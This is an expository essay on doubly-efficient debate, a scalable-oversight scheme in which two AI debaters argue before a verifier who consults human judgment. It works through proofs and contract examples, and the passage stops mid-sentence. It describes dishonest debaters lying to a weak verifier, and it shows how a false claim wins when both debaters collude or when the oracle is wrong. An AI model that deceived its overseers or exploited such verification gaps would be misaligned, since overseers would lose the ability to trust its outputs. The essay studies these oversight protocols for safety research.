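# Doubly-efficient debate and the correct answer as the output of a program that consults human judgment

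## The problem, and the terms needed to state it

Doubly-efficient debate is a theoretical model for checking AI systems' work when it is too long for a person to check in full. Two AI systems take opposite sides on a yes-or-no question, and a simple procedure picks the winner after asking a human very few questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) introduced the model and proved theorems about it in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their work belongs to the field of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose output people cannot easily judge unaided.

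Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a language model that drafts a law or a commercial contract. Developers often train language models by having people rate the outputs and then adjusting the model towards those that earned good ratings. This is hard to do for a contract because its rating depends on every passage. Even a single character can matter, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to companies and governments that lost millions over misplaced commas. There is also no formula for deciding whether a passage is right, because contracts use ordinary language and refer to things in the world, and people (in the worst case a court) decide what they mean. The paper states that correctness in this setting "is defined by human judgement".

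Suppose a draft contract has 400 clauses and a lawyer needs five minutes for each. Rating that one draft takes more than 33 hours, and training needs a great many rated drafts. A finished contract has no score to count, unlike a finished game of Go, where anyone can work out who won. DeepMind's AlphaZero needed only that result to train against itself until it was stronger than any human, even though no human could have told it which moves to make.

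### A program that consults a judge

Proving anything about this situation requires a mathematical stand-in for the result of careful human judgment of the whole contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build theirs from two old ideas in computer science, the program and the oracle.

A program, M, is a list of instructions that a machine or a person can follow mechanically. "Go through the clauses in order and output yes if none is longer than 200 words" is a program. In the theorems, M is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. For language models, the 2023 paper interprets M more loosely, as a set of rules and instructions in plain language.

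An oracle, O, is a black box that answers any question in one step without explaining its answer. Here it stands for human judgment: given the question "Does clause 12 cap the supplier's liability?", it returns "yes". It can also stand for other outside information, such as search results or camera readings. A real lawyer takes longer than one step, but treating each answer as one step lets us count the questions that reach a human separately from the machine's routine work. Keeping the number of those questions low matters more than reducing the machine's work.

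An oracle program is a program that can, at any point in its run, ask an oracle a question and use the answer in later steps. For example, the program M could be "for each clause, ask O whether it does what the client wants, and output yes if every answer is yes". M^O(x) denotes the output of M on input x when O answers the questions. If x is the 400-clause draft and O is the lawyer, who approves 399 clauses and rejects one, then M^O(x) is no. The output depends on O as well as on M and x, since a more lenient lawyer might have approved all 400 clauses, and M would then have output yes for the same contract.

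Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, treats a yes-or-no problem as the set of all inputs for which the answer is yes. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* identifies the problem of telling whether a number is prime with the set of prime numbers, each written as a string of zeros and ones. Theorists call such a set of strings a "language". A program decides a language if it outputs yes on every string in the set and no on every string outside it. The acceptable contracts are therefore also a language, the set of drafts x for which M^O(x) is yes.

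The restriction to yes and no still allows for long answers, because one can recover them from a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer's first letter comes before N in the alphabet.

### What counts as a modest cost

Theorists measure a program's running time by the number of basic steps it takes, as a function of the input's length n. A program runs in polynomial time if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential time means growth like 2ⁿ. For an input of length 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. By convention, theorists treat problems as feasible for computers if they can be solved in polynomial time. This is only a rough guide, since a program that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is impractical to run.

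The notation O(...) gives a rate of growth and ignores constant factors. A cost of O(n²) is at most some fixed multiple of n² once n is large. The debate theorems mostly measure costs against T, the number of steps in a run of the program M:

- O(T log T) is slightly more than the cost of running M. For a run of a million steps, log T (in base 2) is about 20.
- O(log T) is tiny by comparison, and barely moves when the run doubles in length.
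- O(1) is a fixed number that does not grow with T at all, though the notation leaves open whether that number is three or three million.

In this literature, the letter O is growth notation when a formula in parentheses follows it, and it stands for the human judge when it appears alone or as a superscript, as in M^O.

### From interactive proofs to debate

Complexity theorists have studied weak checkers of strong machines since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak but honest verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier may ask questions along the way. In a good protocol, a prover who follows the rules can convince the verifier of a true claim, while any prover, however clever, has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time verifier can check any computation that fits in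 a polynomial amount of memory, even one that runs for exponentially many steps. The problems that such computations solve form the class PSPACE. The verifier can therefore be far weaker than the prover, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a powerful AI. However, Shamir's result covers only problems with exact mathematical definitions, and it fails in general once the computation may consult a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around that obstacle by making two provers compete.

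The competition comes from an earlier proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI agents see a question, each commit to an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". One agent's win is the other's loss, and the agents learn by playing against copies of themselves. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

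Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees this single line of argument, not a full list of considerations for and against each destination. If both agents play well, each has chosen the best reply available at every turn, so the outcome of this line is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue.

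To find out which problems debate could settle in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. If only Alice speaks, such a judge can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone supplies them. Each further round of replies appears to let the judge settle more problems. With polynomially many rounds, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play yields the right answer.

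The result can be illustrated by counting the primes below one million, of which there are 78,498. Suppose Alice claims 78,499. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half, and the two figures must add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two figures is wrong. Bob names a wrong half, Alice splits it in two and gives a count for each part, and they continue. After twenty rounds a single number remains, and Alice is committed to a false count for it. The judge only has to check the additions and test whether that one number is prime. If Alice had given the true count at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

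The 2018 paper warns that such arguments "are analogies only". The warning matters because the theorem lets its user choose a judge to suit the problem, and human judges are not chosen that way. Whether people judge well enough for honesty to win is an empirical question. The paper's one experiment used an image classifier as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With randomly selected pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the dishonest one had to commit to a false label in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images. That is a large gain, but neither debater could lie about the evidence itself.

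### Why unlimited debaters are a problem

The prime-counting debate is easy for the judge but hard for Alice, the honest debater, who has to know the true count for every range Bob might choose. For numbers up to n binary digits long, the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps. At n = 1,000 that is far more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no physical system could achieve the perfect play that the theorem describes.

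Limits on computing power may hurt the honest debater more than the dishonest one, because a false claim can take little computation to make up and a lot to expose. If Bob cannot compute the true count for either half of the range, he can only guess which half contains Alice's error, and he may well guess wrong. A theorem that ignores the computation needed for refutation therefore gives little support to the hope that lies are harder to sustain than to refute. In the slides for a conference talk on the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras listed this problem among the gaps in the earlier model. They also listed two gaps concerning human judgments, which are noisy and expensive enough to call for a tight bound on how many a debate uses.

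"Doubly-efficient" refers to limits on the work of two parties, the verifier and the honest debater. The term comes from work by Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum on delegating a computation to an untrusted machine. In the debate version, the verifier must do little work and put few questions to the oracle, ideally a fixed number however long the program runs. The honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, and in the simplest theorems it needs only O(T log T) steps, not much more than running the program once. The dishonest debater is deliberately left without a limit, because a guarantee that honesty wins is stronger if it holds against an opponent with far greater resources. Applied to the contract, doubly-efficient debate would mean training on the whole document while showing a lawyer only a small, fixed number of its sentences.

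The limit on the honest debater is harder to achieve than the limit on the judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) returned to all-powerful debaters and counted how many bits the verifier has to read. They found that O(log n) bits suffice for every problem that a polynomial-length debate with a polynomial-time verifier can decide. A debate can therefore need very little of the judge's attention and still require more computation than any real debater could do.

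To make debate efficient on both sides, the 2023 theorems cover less than all of PSPACE. They apply to computations that a human could check step by step, given enough time to read the whole record. They also assume that the debaters can predict human answers very accurately, an assumption that Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may overestimate AI systems.

Within those limits, a debate establishes the output M^O(x). In the theorems, a debater is honest if it follows the protocol and its claim matches that output. One program for the 400-clause contract might query the lawyer about each clause separately. A second might also query the lawyer about whether the clauses in each of the 79,800 pairs conflict. If clause 4 requires payment within thirty days and clause 219 allows sixty, the first program may output yes and the second no, even though the same lawyer answers every question consistently.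 A sound debate protocol would give the correct output for whichever program was used.

This raises the question of what it means to call M^O(x) the correct answer when the client wanted to know whether the contract is any good. Another question is who writes M, since somebody has to choose between the two programs before the debate starts.

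## How two debaters establish what a program outputs

Suppose somebody has already chosen the program M. Its output on a given contract is then fixed, though nobody has worked it out yet. Debater A claims the output is yes, debater B disputes this, and exactly one of them is right.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' formal model, the debaters A and B and the verifier V all receive the input x and can consult O. A and B exchange messages for a set number of rounds. V then reads messages, may consult O, and outputs 1 if A has won or 0 if B has.

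### What the rules must guarantee

Definition 4.1 in the 2023 paper sets the standard that a debate's rules must meet. A (P_time, V_time, q)-debate protocol consists of the verifier V and a prescribed strategy for each debater. These strategies, also written A and B, each take at most P_time steps. V takes at most V_time steps and makes at most q queries to O.

Let L be the set of inputs on which M outputs yes, and let a and b stand for everything that A and B write during the debate. The protocol decides L with completeness c and soundness s, where 1 ≥ c > 1/2 > s ≥ 0, if it meets two conditions:

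- **Completeness:** if x is in L, then P[V^O(x, a, b) = 1] ≥ c when A plays against any opponent B′, however much computing time B′ uses.
- **Soundness:** if x is not in L, then P[V^O(x, a, b) = 1] ≤ s when B plays against any opponent A′, however much computing time A′ uses.

P[...] is the probability of the event in the brackets. So if the program's output is yes, a debater A who follows the rules wins with probability at least c against anybody. If the output is no, A wins with probability at most s whatever it tries, provided that B follows the rules. When c = 1 and s = 0 the honest debater always wins, and the protocol decides L "deterministically". Both protocols in this section do so, because they assume that O always gives the same answer to the same question. (Human answers that vary call for values of c and s between these extremes.)

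The definition fixes the honest strategy before the opponent chooses how to play. A weaker definition would guarantee only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which might differ each time and be hard to find. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, call honesty a dominant strategy when it wins whatever the opponent does. They argue that training AI systems towards a dominant strategy is much more stable in practice than training them towards the weaker kind of solution.

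A protocol can satisfy Definition 4.1 without being efficient. To count as doubly-efficient, its P_time must be polynomial in the input's length n, its V_time must grow at most linearly with n and with the length l of a question to O, and its q must grow more slowly than n.

### Checking a single step

The simplest protocol of this kind uses the transcript, a record of every step M takes. For a Turing machine that runs for T steps, the transcript is a string of T bits. Entry t is the bit that M writes at step t, and the last entry is the output. Each entry depends on the input and on a limited number of earlier entries, whose positions the paper calls I(t). An ordinary step reads a fixed number of entries, but a step that consults O may depend on all l bits of the question.

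The debate then goes as follows:

1. A writes out a string that is supposed to be the transcript of M on x. It has to end in 1, since A claims that the output is yes.
2. B names one step t where A's entry is supposedly wrong, and lists the positions I(t).
3. V reads the entries at those positions and carries out step t itself. If M consults O at that step, V puts the question to a human. A wins if the result matches A's entry, and B wins if it does not.

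Take a contract with five clauses. M asks O "Is this clear?" about each clause and outputs yes only if all five answers are yes. Clause 4 reads "The supplier shall notify the buyer's agent once he has inspected the goods", which leaves open whether the supplier or the agent does the inspecting. A human would answer that it is not clear, so M's output is no. A claims yes anyway. If we count each question as one step, A's record differs from the true run in two places:

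| Step | What M does | True run | A's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks O about clause 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | Asks O about clause 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | Asks O about clause 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | Asks O about clause 4 | no | yes |
| 5 | Asks O about clause 5 | yes | yes |
| 6 | Outputs yes if entries 1 to 5 are all yes | no | yes |

B runs M, predicts that a human will find clause 4 unclear, and names step 4. V shows a human clause 4 with the question "Is this clear?" The human answers no, which contradicts A's record, so B wins. Neither debater addresses the human. In the 2018 proposal, a judge weighs the debaters' arguments, but here the human only answers a question that is already part of running M.

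B has to name the step where A made the error. If B had named step 6, it would have lost, because the five earlier entries are all yes and A's final yes follows from them. That final yes is false only because the entry at step 4 is false. If A had instead recorded the truth about clause 4 and lied at step 6, B would have named step 6, and V would have found the mistake by reading the five earlier answers, without asking a human.

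Now suppose that a human would find all five clauses clear and that B is the liar. A writes down the true transcript. B objects to step 2, V asks a human about clause 2, the human answers yes, and A wins. B would also have lost by objecting to any other step, since every entry is correct.

The saving is small with five clauses but very large with 10,000. The program needs one change for 10,000 clauses, because checking a last step that reads 10,000 entries would be a lot of work for V. M can instead update a running result after each clause, so that every step reads only one or two entries. The record then has 19,999 entries, 10,000 for the answers and 9,999 for combining them. B still names one step, and V still asks a human at most one question. At five minutes a clause, a lawyer would need more than 830 hours to answer every question, while the debate takes at most five minutes of the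 lawyer's time.

### Why a lie always leaves a faulty step

The same reasoning works for any program. Suppose that M outputs 0 but A's record ends in 1. The record and the true transcript differ at the last entry, so there is a first entry, t, at which they differ. Step t reads only the input and earlier entries, all of which A has recorded correctly. M computes the true value of entry t from them, but A has written the other value. Entry t therefore does not follow from the entries it depends on, and V will discover this if it checks step t. B can find t by running M once and comparing its own transcript with A's.

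If M outputs 1, A runs M and records the transcript. Every entry then follows from the ones it depends on, so V's check succeeds whichever entry B points to.

The protocol works even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. If B is dishonest and A's transcript is true, there is no false step for B to find. If A is dishonest, any transcript that starts from the real input and ends in the wrong output must contain a false step.

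V must be able to check the positions I(t), because a lying B could otherwise send V to the wrong entries and make a correct step look false. In the contract program, the instructions determine which entries each step reads, so V can check B's list against them. In other programs the positions depend on earlier results, but complexity theorists have a standard way to rewrite a program to remove this dependence, which makes the run longer by a factor of about log T.

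By Theorem 5.3, if an oracle program M decides L in T steps with questions of length l, there is an (O(T log T), O(l log T), O(1))-debate protocol with cross-examination that deterministically decides L. The three terms bound each debater's steps, V's steps, and the number of questions to O, which is at most one. Each debater runs M once, and the factor log T comes from keeping track of M's position on its tape. V reads at most about l entries, each with an address of about log T bits, and performs one step of M. For a run of a million steps with questions 2,000 bits long, each debater needs about 20 million steps and V about 40,000, ignoring constant factors.

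The paper defines cross-examination as letting V read selected parts of the record and letting any party question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. The protocol above needs only the selective reading. Separate copies become useful when human answers vary. The idea is that a liar will find it harder to keep its story consistent across copies. This is easy to arrange with language models, since one can ask the same model the question after removing the earlier messages from its context. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a version in which a debater may erase its opponent's memory of the debate at any point and ask it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. The answer then counts in the main debate.

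### Halving the dispute

Theorem 5.1 covers debates without cross-examination, in which V reads everything the debaters write. A full transcript would be too long for V to read, so A reveals only a few snapshots of the run. A snapshot, or configuration, records everything M needs to continue from that point: its memory contents, tape position and place in the instructions. S is the amount of memory M uses.

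A begins by claiming that M gets from its starting configuration to one with output yes in T steps. It then states the configuration after T/2 steps. If the overall claim is false, A must have made a false claim about the first half of the run or about the second. B says which half is false, A states the configuration in the middle of that half, and they continue. After about log T rounds, A has committed itself to two configurations that are one step apart. V checks that all the configurations are valid and that M really does get from one to the other in that step, which may require a question to O. This is the method of the prime-counting debate, applied to a program's run instead of a range of numbers. (The protocol as printed in the 2023 paper continues with the half that B did not dispute. That is evidently a slip, since the proof needs the disputed half.)

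In the 10,000-clause contract, a snapshot can consist of the number of clauses checked so far and whether all of them were clear. Suppose that only clause 4 is unclear. A claims that the first 5,000 clauses were all clear, and B disputes the first half. A then claims the same about the first 2,500, and B again disputes the first half. After 14 rounds, A has claimed that everything was clear up to clause 3 and still clear after clause 4. V asks a human about clause 4, and A loses. A could have admitted at the start that the result was already no after 5,000 clauses, but it would then have had to defend a second half in which the result changes from no back to yes, which no step of M does.

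The protocol's bounds are (O(T log T), O(S log T), O(1)). An honest A runs M once. An honest B runs M on shorter and shorter stretches, which add up to O(T) steps. V reads about log T snapshots, each of size S, and asks at most one question. V has little to read for the clarity program, because its snapshots are tiny. A program that keeps notes on how every defined term is used might have snapshots as long as the contract. V would then do better with the cross-examination protocol, where V's work does not depend on S.

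Competition also makes V's work simpler than it would be with a single untrusted prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a protocol by Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum as the best known for a single prover. The work it requires grows with S² instead of S. Like Shamir's result, it does not apply to programs that consult a black box.

Neither debate protocol is new to computer science. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 conference version that these results are closely related to classical ones. Cryptographers have used a similar method, called refereed delegation, to check work done on rented computers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) credits Uriel Feige and colleagues with the general model, in which a weak verifier works with several provers, one of whom is honest.

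*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a refereed system for neural networks. When two companies train the same network for a client and report different results, a referee finds the first training step at which their records diverge, then the first operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The hard part was ensuring that two honest companies would get the same result, since different chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that forces the order of the additions. In a debate about human judgment, two debaters who both try to be accurate may likewise predict different human answers, which no library can prevent.

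### Who answers for the judge in practice

In the theorems, A, B and V all consult the same O. In a real system, A and B would predict what a human would answer, while V would ask an actual person. A language model can make such predictions because it learns about human judgment from a large amount of text about what people think, and from further training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not assume that a debater will report its predictions truthfully. They insist that V consult real people because they want the trained systems to make decisions that real people would agree with.

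The human time needed for training therefore depends only on V's questions. Suppose developers train the debaters on 100,000 draft contracts of 400 clauses each. If lawyers answered every question in the program at five minutes each, they would need more than 3.3 million hours. Answering one question per draft would take about 8,300 hours.

The debaters have to predict everything else, and the theorems allow no errors. Suppose an honest A predicts human answers correctly 99.9% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Over 10,000 clauses it will make about ten mistakes, and its chance of writing a flawless record is about 1 in 22,000. A dishonest B wins if it can spot a single mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the theorems can be extended to debaters who have only an approximately correct version of O.

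In training, A and B play the debate as a game in which A's expected payoff is the probability that V outputs 1 and B's is the probability that V outputs 0. By Definition 4.1, the debater with the correct claim always has a strategy that wins more often than not and takes little computation. This gives developers a reason to expect that systems trained to win will learn to argue for the correct output, but it doesn't prove that they will, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the result conditional on training succeeding.

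Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on having two equally able AI systems, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Definition 4.1 does not require equal ability. The dishonest debater can be far stronger, as long as the honest one can run M and predict O. But the theorems do require one debater to follow the protocol. If A lies about clause 4 and B objects to clause 2, a human will confirm that clause 2 is clear and A will win with a false claim. Refereed delegation has the same weakness, since the referee in Verde accepts a wrong result if every company is dishonest.

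A safety argument based on debate therefore needs further assumptions. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Besides debate, the one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), needs good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training has explored enough different strategies to find the good ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tests debate as a source of training rewards, adds the assumption that training converges on the strategies the theory predicts.

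These assumptions matter most once training is over. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' account of deployment, A and B still debate, but no human answers questions. The user trusts A's output as long as B does not point out a flaw. For a new 10,000-clause contract, no human reads even the one disputed clause, and human judgment enters only through what the debaters learned to predict. UK AISI instead relies on online training, which continues while the system is in use, and even then claims a sufficient result only for low-stakes settings.

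### Bits read and questions asked

Besides asking a human a question, the verifier V has to read B's objection and the relevant parts of A's record. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, February 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a verifier has to read, from the input and the debate together, to decide every case correctly.

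Their upper bound uses circuits instead of Turing machines. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. Alice argues for 0 in this paper, so Bob can also win by pointing out that her record ends in 1. If the circuit has s gates, the verifier reads log s bits to learn which gate Bob named, one bit for the output Alice claims for it, and two for its inputs. The total is log s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of 2²⁰ (about a million) gates.

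No protocol can do much better on problems where every bit of the input matters. If a verifier reads k bits and chooses each one based on the bits it has already read, there are at most 2ᵏ positions it could ever read. Those positions must include all n input bits, so k must be at least log n. A verifier that chooses positions at random and may err a third of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits.

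The same trick can shorten an existing debate. Suppose two debaters have finished a long exchange that the verifier would normally have to read in full. Alice can write out the verifier's computation gate by gate, and Bob can name one gate for the verifier to check. The 2026 paper uses this method to reach its general bound of O(log n) bits. For an input of a million bits, its conclusion gives a figure of about 20 queries, however complex the problem. That figure is close to the lower bound. The upper bound depends on the size of the verifier's circuit and is 63 bits if the circuit has n³ gates.

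Of the 23 bits in the example, 20 are an address and three are entries in a table, so a machine could read them all in an instant, and none is a human judgment. A question that does need human judgment, such as "Is clause 4 clear?", is one query to O, but it may take thousands of bits to write down and five minutes to answer. The 2026 model has no oracle for human judgment, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how such questions would affect the total. The general result needs all-powerful debaters, but the circuit protocol does not, because Alice and Bob only have to evaluate the circuit once. Another open problem in the paper is whether reading a logarithmic number of bits is still enough when the debaters have limited computing power.

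### What "honest" means in the theorems

The honest debater in these results is the one that claims M's true output, whatever it believes about the world. Suppose A knows of many court decisions in which "he", in sentences like clause 4, always refers to the agent. A may sincerely believe that the clause is clear. But if a human would answer that it is unclear, M^O(x) is no. If A then argues for yes, it is the dishonest debater, and B will win by naming step 4.

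Both debaters may also know something important that M's queries don't cover. Suppose all five clauses are clear, but two of them together oblige the client to pay twice for the same goods. M's queries cover only clarity, so it outputs yes. The honest debater has to defend that answer and will win.

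## Why the theorems hold for any judge, and what they leave unsaid about truth

In the last example, the honest debater wins by defending a contract that makes the client pay twice, because M asks only about clarity. A badly chosen program is one way for the output M^O(x) to mislead. A mistaken judge is another. M could ask all the right questions and O could answer them wrongly, and every theorem in the previous section would still hold. The argument for this has three steps:

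1. The theorems hold for every program M and every oracle O.
2. Their proofs use no property that connects O's answers with the facts.
3. The theorems therefore guarantee agreement with M^O(x), and leave open whether M^O(x) is true.

### Any function can be the judge

The theorems hold for every oracle because of how an oracle is defined. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it as a function from strings of l bits to a single bit, with no other conditions, so it assigns a yes or a no to every question that can be written in l bits. If questions were three bits long, there would be eight of them and 2⁸ = 256 ways to answer them all, and each would count as an oracle, including the one that answers yes to everything.

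The proofs require O to be consistent, but not accurate. When V repeats the question about clause 4, O gives the same answer as in the true transcript, which exposes A's false entry whether or not the clause is actually clear. Suppose O answered yes to "Is this clear?" exactly when the clause had an even number of letters. The debate over the five clauses would run as before, and the honest debater would win by counting letters.

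The theorem for human answers that vary adds a limit on how strongly M's output may react to small changes in the probabilities of O's answers, but it doesn't require those answers to be accurate. The theorems for a witness (a proposed solution, such as a plan with its justification) use the same protocols with the witness as extra input.

Reversing the oracle confirms the conclusion. Suppose O′ gives the opposite answer to O on every question, and M queries its oracle on whether clause 4 is clear and outputs the reply. Then M^O(x) and M^O′(x) differ, so at least one of them is false. Theorem 5.3 covers both oracles, so the honest debater wins in both cases, and in at least one of them its claim is false.

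This isn't a flaw in the theorems. If O answers M's questions truly, and if true answers settle what the client wants to know, then M's output is true and debate establishes it with one human answer. But both premises need outside support, such as a record of how the lawyer's earlier judgments held up in court. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the practical aim as verifying that a model's computations "actually solve the intended task, and are executed correctly". Once M and O are fixed, the theorems deal with the execution. They concede that human judgments in practice are likely to be flawed, and they list wrong answers from O among the open problems.

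### One patient, two panels

An invented medical case shows why the choice of judge can matter. A patient has pneumonia, and the input x is a treatment plan with three parts: bed rest, removing a pint of blood, and plenty to drink. For each part, M queries a panel of doctors: "Is this likely to do the patient more good than harm?" It outputs yes if the majority answers yes each time. The panel could be made up of doctors from 1850, when many still treated pneumonia by bloodletting, or of doctors practising today.

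| Step | What M does | Panel from 1850 | Panel from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about rest in bed | yes | yes |
| 2 | Asks about removing a pint of blood | yes | no |
| 3 | Asks about plenty to drink | yes | yes |
| 4 | Outputs yes if entries 1 to 3 are all yes | yes | no |

In the debate before the 1850 panel, A claims yes and writes down the true transcript, and B objects to step 2. V asks the panel about removing blood, the panel answers yes, and B loses. B would lose even if it knew all of modern medicine, because the debaters never address the panel, so B cannot explain bacteria or present survival figures. Extra computing power would not help either. In the debate before today's panel, A makes the same claim and writes the same transcript, but B objects to the same step and wins.

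Both debates are sound, and each takes one question. The patient and the plan are the same in both, and losing a pint of blood has the same effect on him whoever sits on the panel, but the correct answer is yes in one debate and no in the other. With the 1850 panel, the debater who is right about bloodletting therefore counts as the dishonest one.

Our good reasons for trusting today's panel more come from medical research. A theorem that holds for both panels is no reason to prefer either, and we cannot use it to identify which of today's answers will be rejected in a century, as bloodletting has been.

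A better program might have gotten a better answer from the doctors of 1850. M could first show them how many patients died after bloodletting and how many similar patients died without it, and then ask about the plan. Some might change their minds. The oracle would still be the same function, because O includes the panel's answers to long questions that contain evidence as well as to short ones. But B cannot add the figures on its own initiative, so whoever writes M has to provide for them.

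### Why researchers want such general theorems

A theorem about a special kind of judge is useful only if real people are judges of that kind, which someone would have to show. The theorems about doubly-efficient debate avoid this by treating the judge as a black box. In the language of complexity theory, these theorems relativise, meaning that they stay true when every party gets access to the same arbitrary oracle. Shamir proved that IP, the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a single prover, equals PSPACE. His theorem does not relativise, because its proof fails with an arbitrary oracle, at a step where a human judge could not help.

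The proof turns logical formulas into polynomials by replacing "NOT x" with 1 − x, "x AND y" with xy, and "x OR y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which multiplies out to x + y − xy. For example, under one rule a contract protects the client if the supplier carries insurance (x = 1) or its parent company guarantees the work (y = 1). The polynomial for this rule is x + y − xy, which matches the rule because it is 1 if the contract has at least one of these protections and 0 if it has neither.

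Unlike the rule, the polynomial also has values when x and y are numbers other than 0 and 1, and the proof uses these extra values. It calculates in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide. For example, the whole numbers from 0 to 100 form a finite field if we divide every result by 101 and keep the remainder.

Suppose that a prover claims that all four combinations of x and y protect the client, when in fact only three do. V can expose this without trying the combinations one by one:

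1. V asks for a formula g(x) that gives the total over both values of y. The true formula is x + 1, for which g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 2 = 3. The prover needs the sum to be 4, so it has to send a false formula, say g(x) = 2.
2. V picks a random element of the field for x, say 37. The prover's formula gives 2 and the true one gives 38. The two formulas agree at only one of the 101 elements, so the prover is almost certainly left with another false claim to defend.
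3. V asks for a formula in y with x fixed at 37. Its values at 0 and 1 must add up to 2. The true formula is 37 − 36y, whose values add up to 38, so the prover has to lie again.
4. V picks a random element for y, say 82, and works out x + y − xy for itself. The result is 14 in this field, and the prover's false formula almost certainly gives something else.

V could more easily have tried all four combinations here, but 1,000 yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and V still needs only about 1,000 rounds. Shamir's theorem also covers formulas that contain "for every" and "there is". Its proof needs further steps to keep the polynomials manageable, but V still finishes by evaluating a polynomial at a random point. In the prime-counting debate, Bob pointed to the half of the range that contained the error. A single prover has no opponent to do this, so V relies on random field elements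 instead.

If a lawyer's judgment replaces the written rule, O(x, y) is her answer to "Does this contract protect the client?" She can answer for the four possible contracts, but the last step of the proof requires her answer for x = 37 and y = 82, and no such contract exists. If her four answers match the rule, the number V needs is again 14. V could calculate it from those answers, but the purpose of the protocol was to avoid collecting them all. For questions 2,000 bits long, the calculation could require 2²⁰⁰⁰ answers.

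For some oracles, IP = PSPACE itself fails, not only its proof. The PCP theorem, which shows how to encode solutions so that a verifier can test them by reading three random bits, also fails for some oracles. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two 1994 papers for these failures, one by Richard Chang and colleagues and one by Lance Fortnow. IP = PSPACE still holds for an oracle that always answers yes, but Chang and colleagues proved that it fails for almost every oracle chosen at random. Guan, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) that IP = PSPACE can be restored by also giving the parties a low-degree extension of the oracle, which is a polynomial of low degree that agrees with O on real questions and also has values at the other points of the field. Nobody knows how to get such an extension when the oracle is a human judge, such as a lawyer.

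UK AISI's alignment team has turned the lesson into a rule of thumb, which Chen and colleagues quote: "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". The team reasons that the verifiers in AI safety are people, and although we can ask people questions, we have no circuit diagram of their judgment to turn into polynomials. It presents relativising as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, and allows exceptions where a stronger verifier is available, such as a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. Guan and colleagues also want results that relativise because we do not know what capabilities future AI systems will have.

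Doubly-efficient debate passes this test because V only makes ordinary queries to O, of the kind that M makes. But any result that relativises holds for both O and the reversed oracle O′, so it cannot establish whether the judge is right.

### Assuming more about the program or the judge

Giving up some of this generality might allow a better result. Chen and colleagues did so for a different purpose, to manage with a single AI system and no opponent. They had to give up something because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) had ruled out a fully general solution in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*. In their setting, the oracle is a random function, and a single untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier that does far less work than the computation itself. They proved that no protocol achieves this for every computation that queries the oracle, even if it allows many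 rounds of interaction or only has to protect against provers with limited computing power.

Chen and colleagues explain the result with a program M whose output depends on every answer it receives. Suppose M asks 10,000 questions and outputs yes if the number of yes answers is even. A prover can reverse the output by changing one answer. If V checks 100 answers at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the false one, whereas in a debate B would point it out.

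Their main way round the obstacle is to consider only robust programs. A program is ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of O's answers change. For example, suppose M asks 1,000 questions and outputs the majority answer, and 700 of the answers are yes. As many as 199 of them could change to no without affecting the output. (In some programs a changed answer also changes the later questions. The definition then counts an answer as changed if it differs from O's answer to the question that M actually reached.)

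With a robust program, V can rely on spot checks. The cheapest protocol in the paper works as follows:

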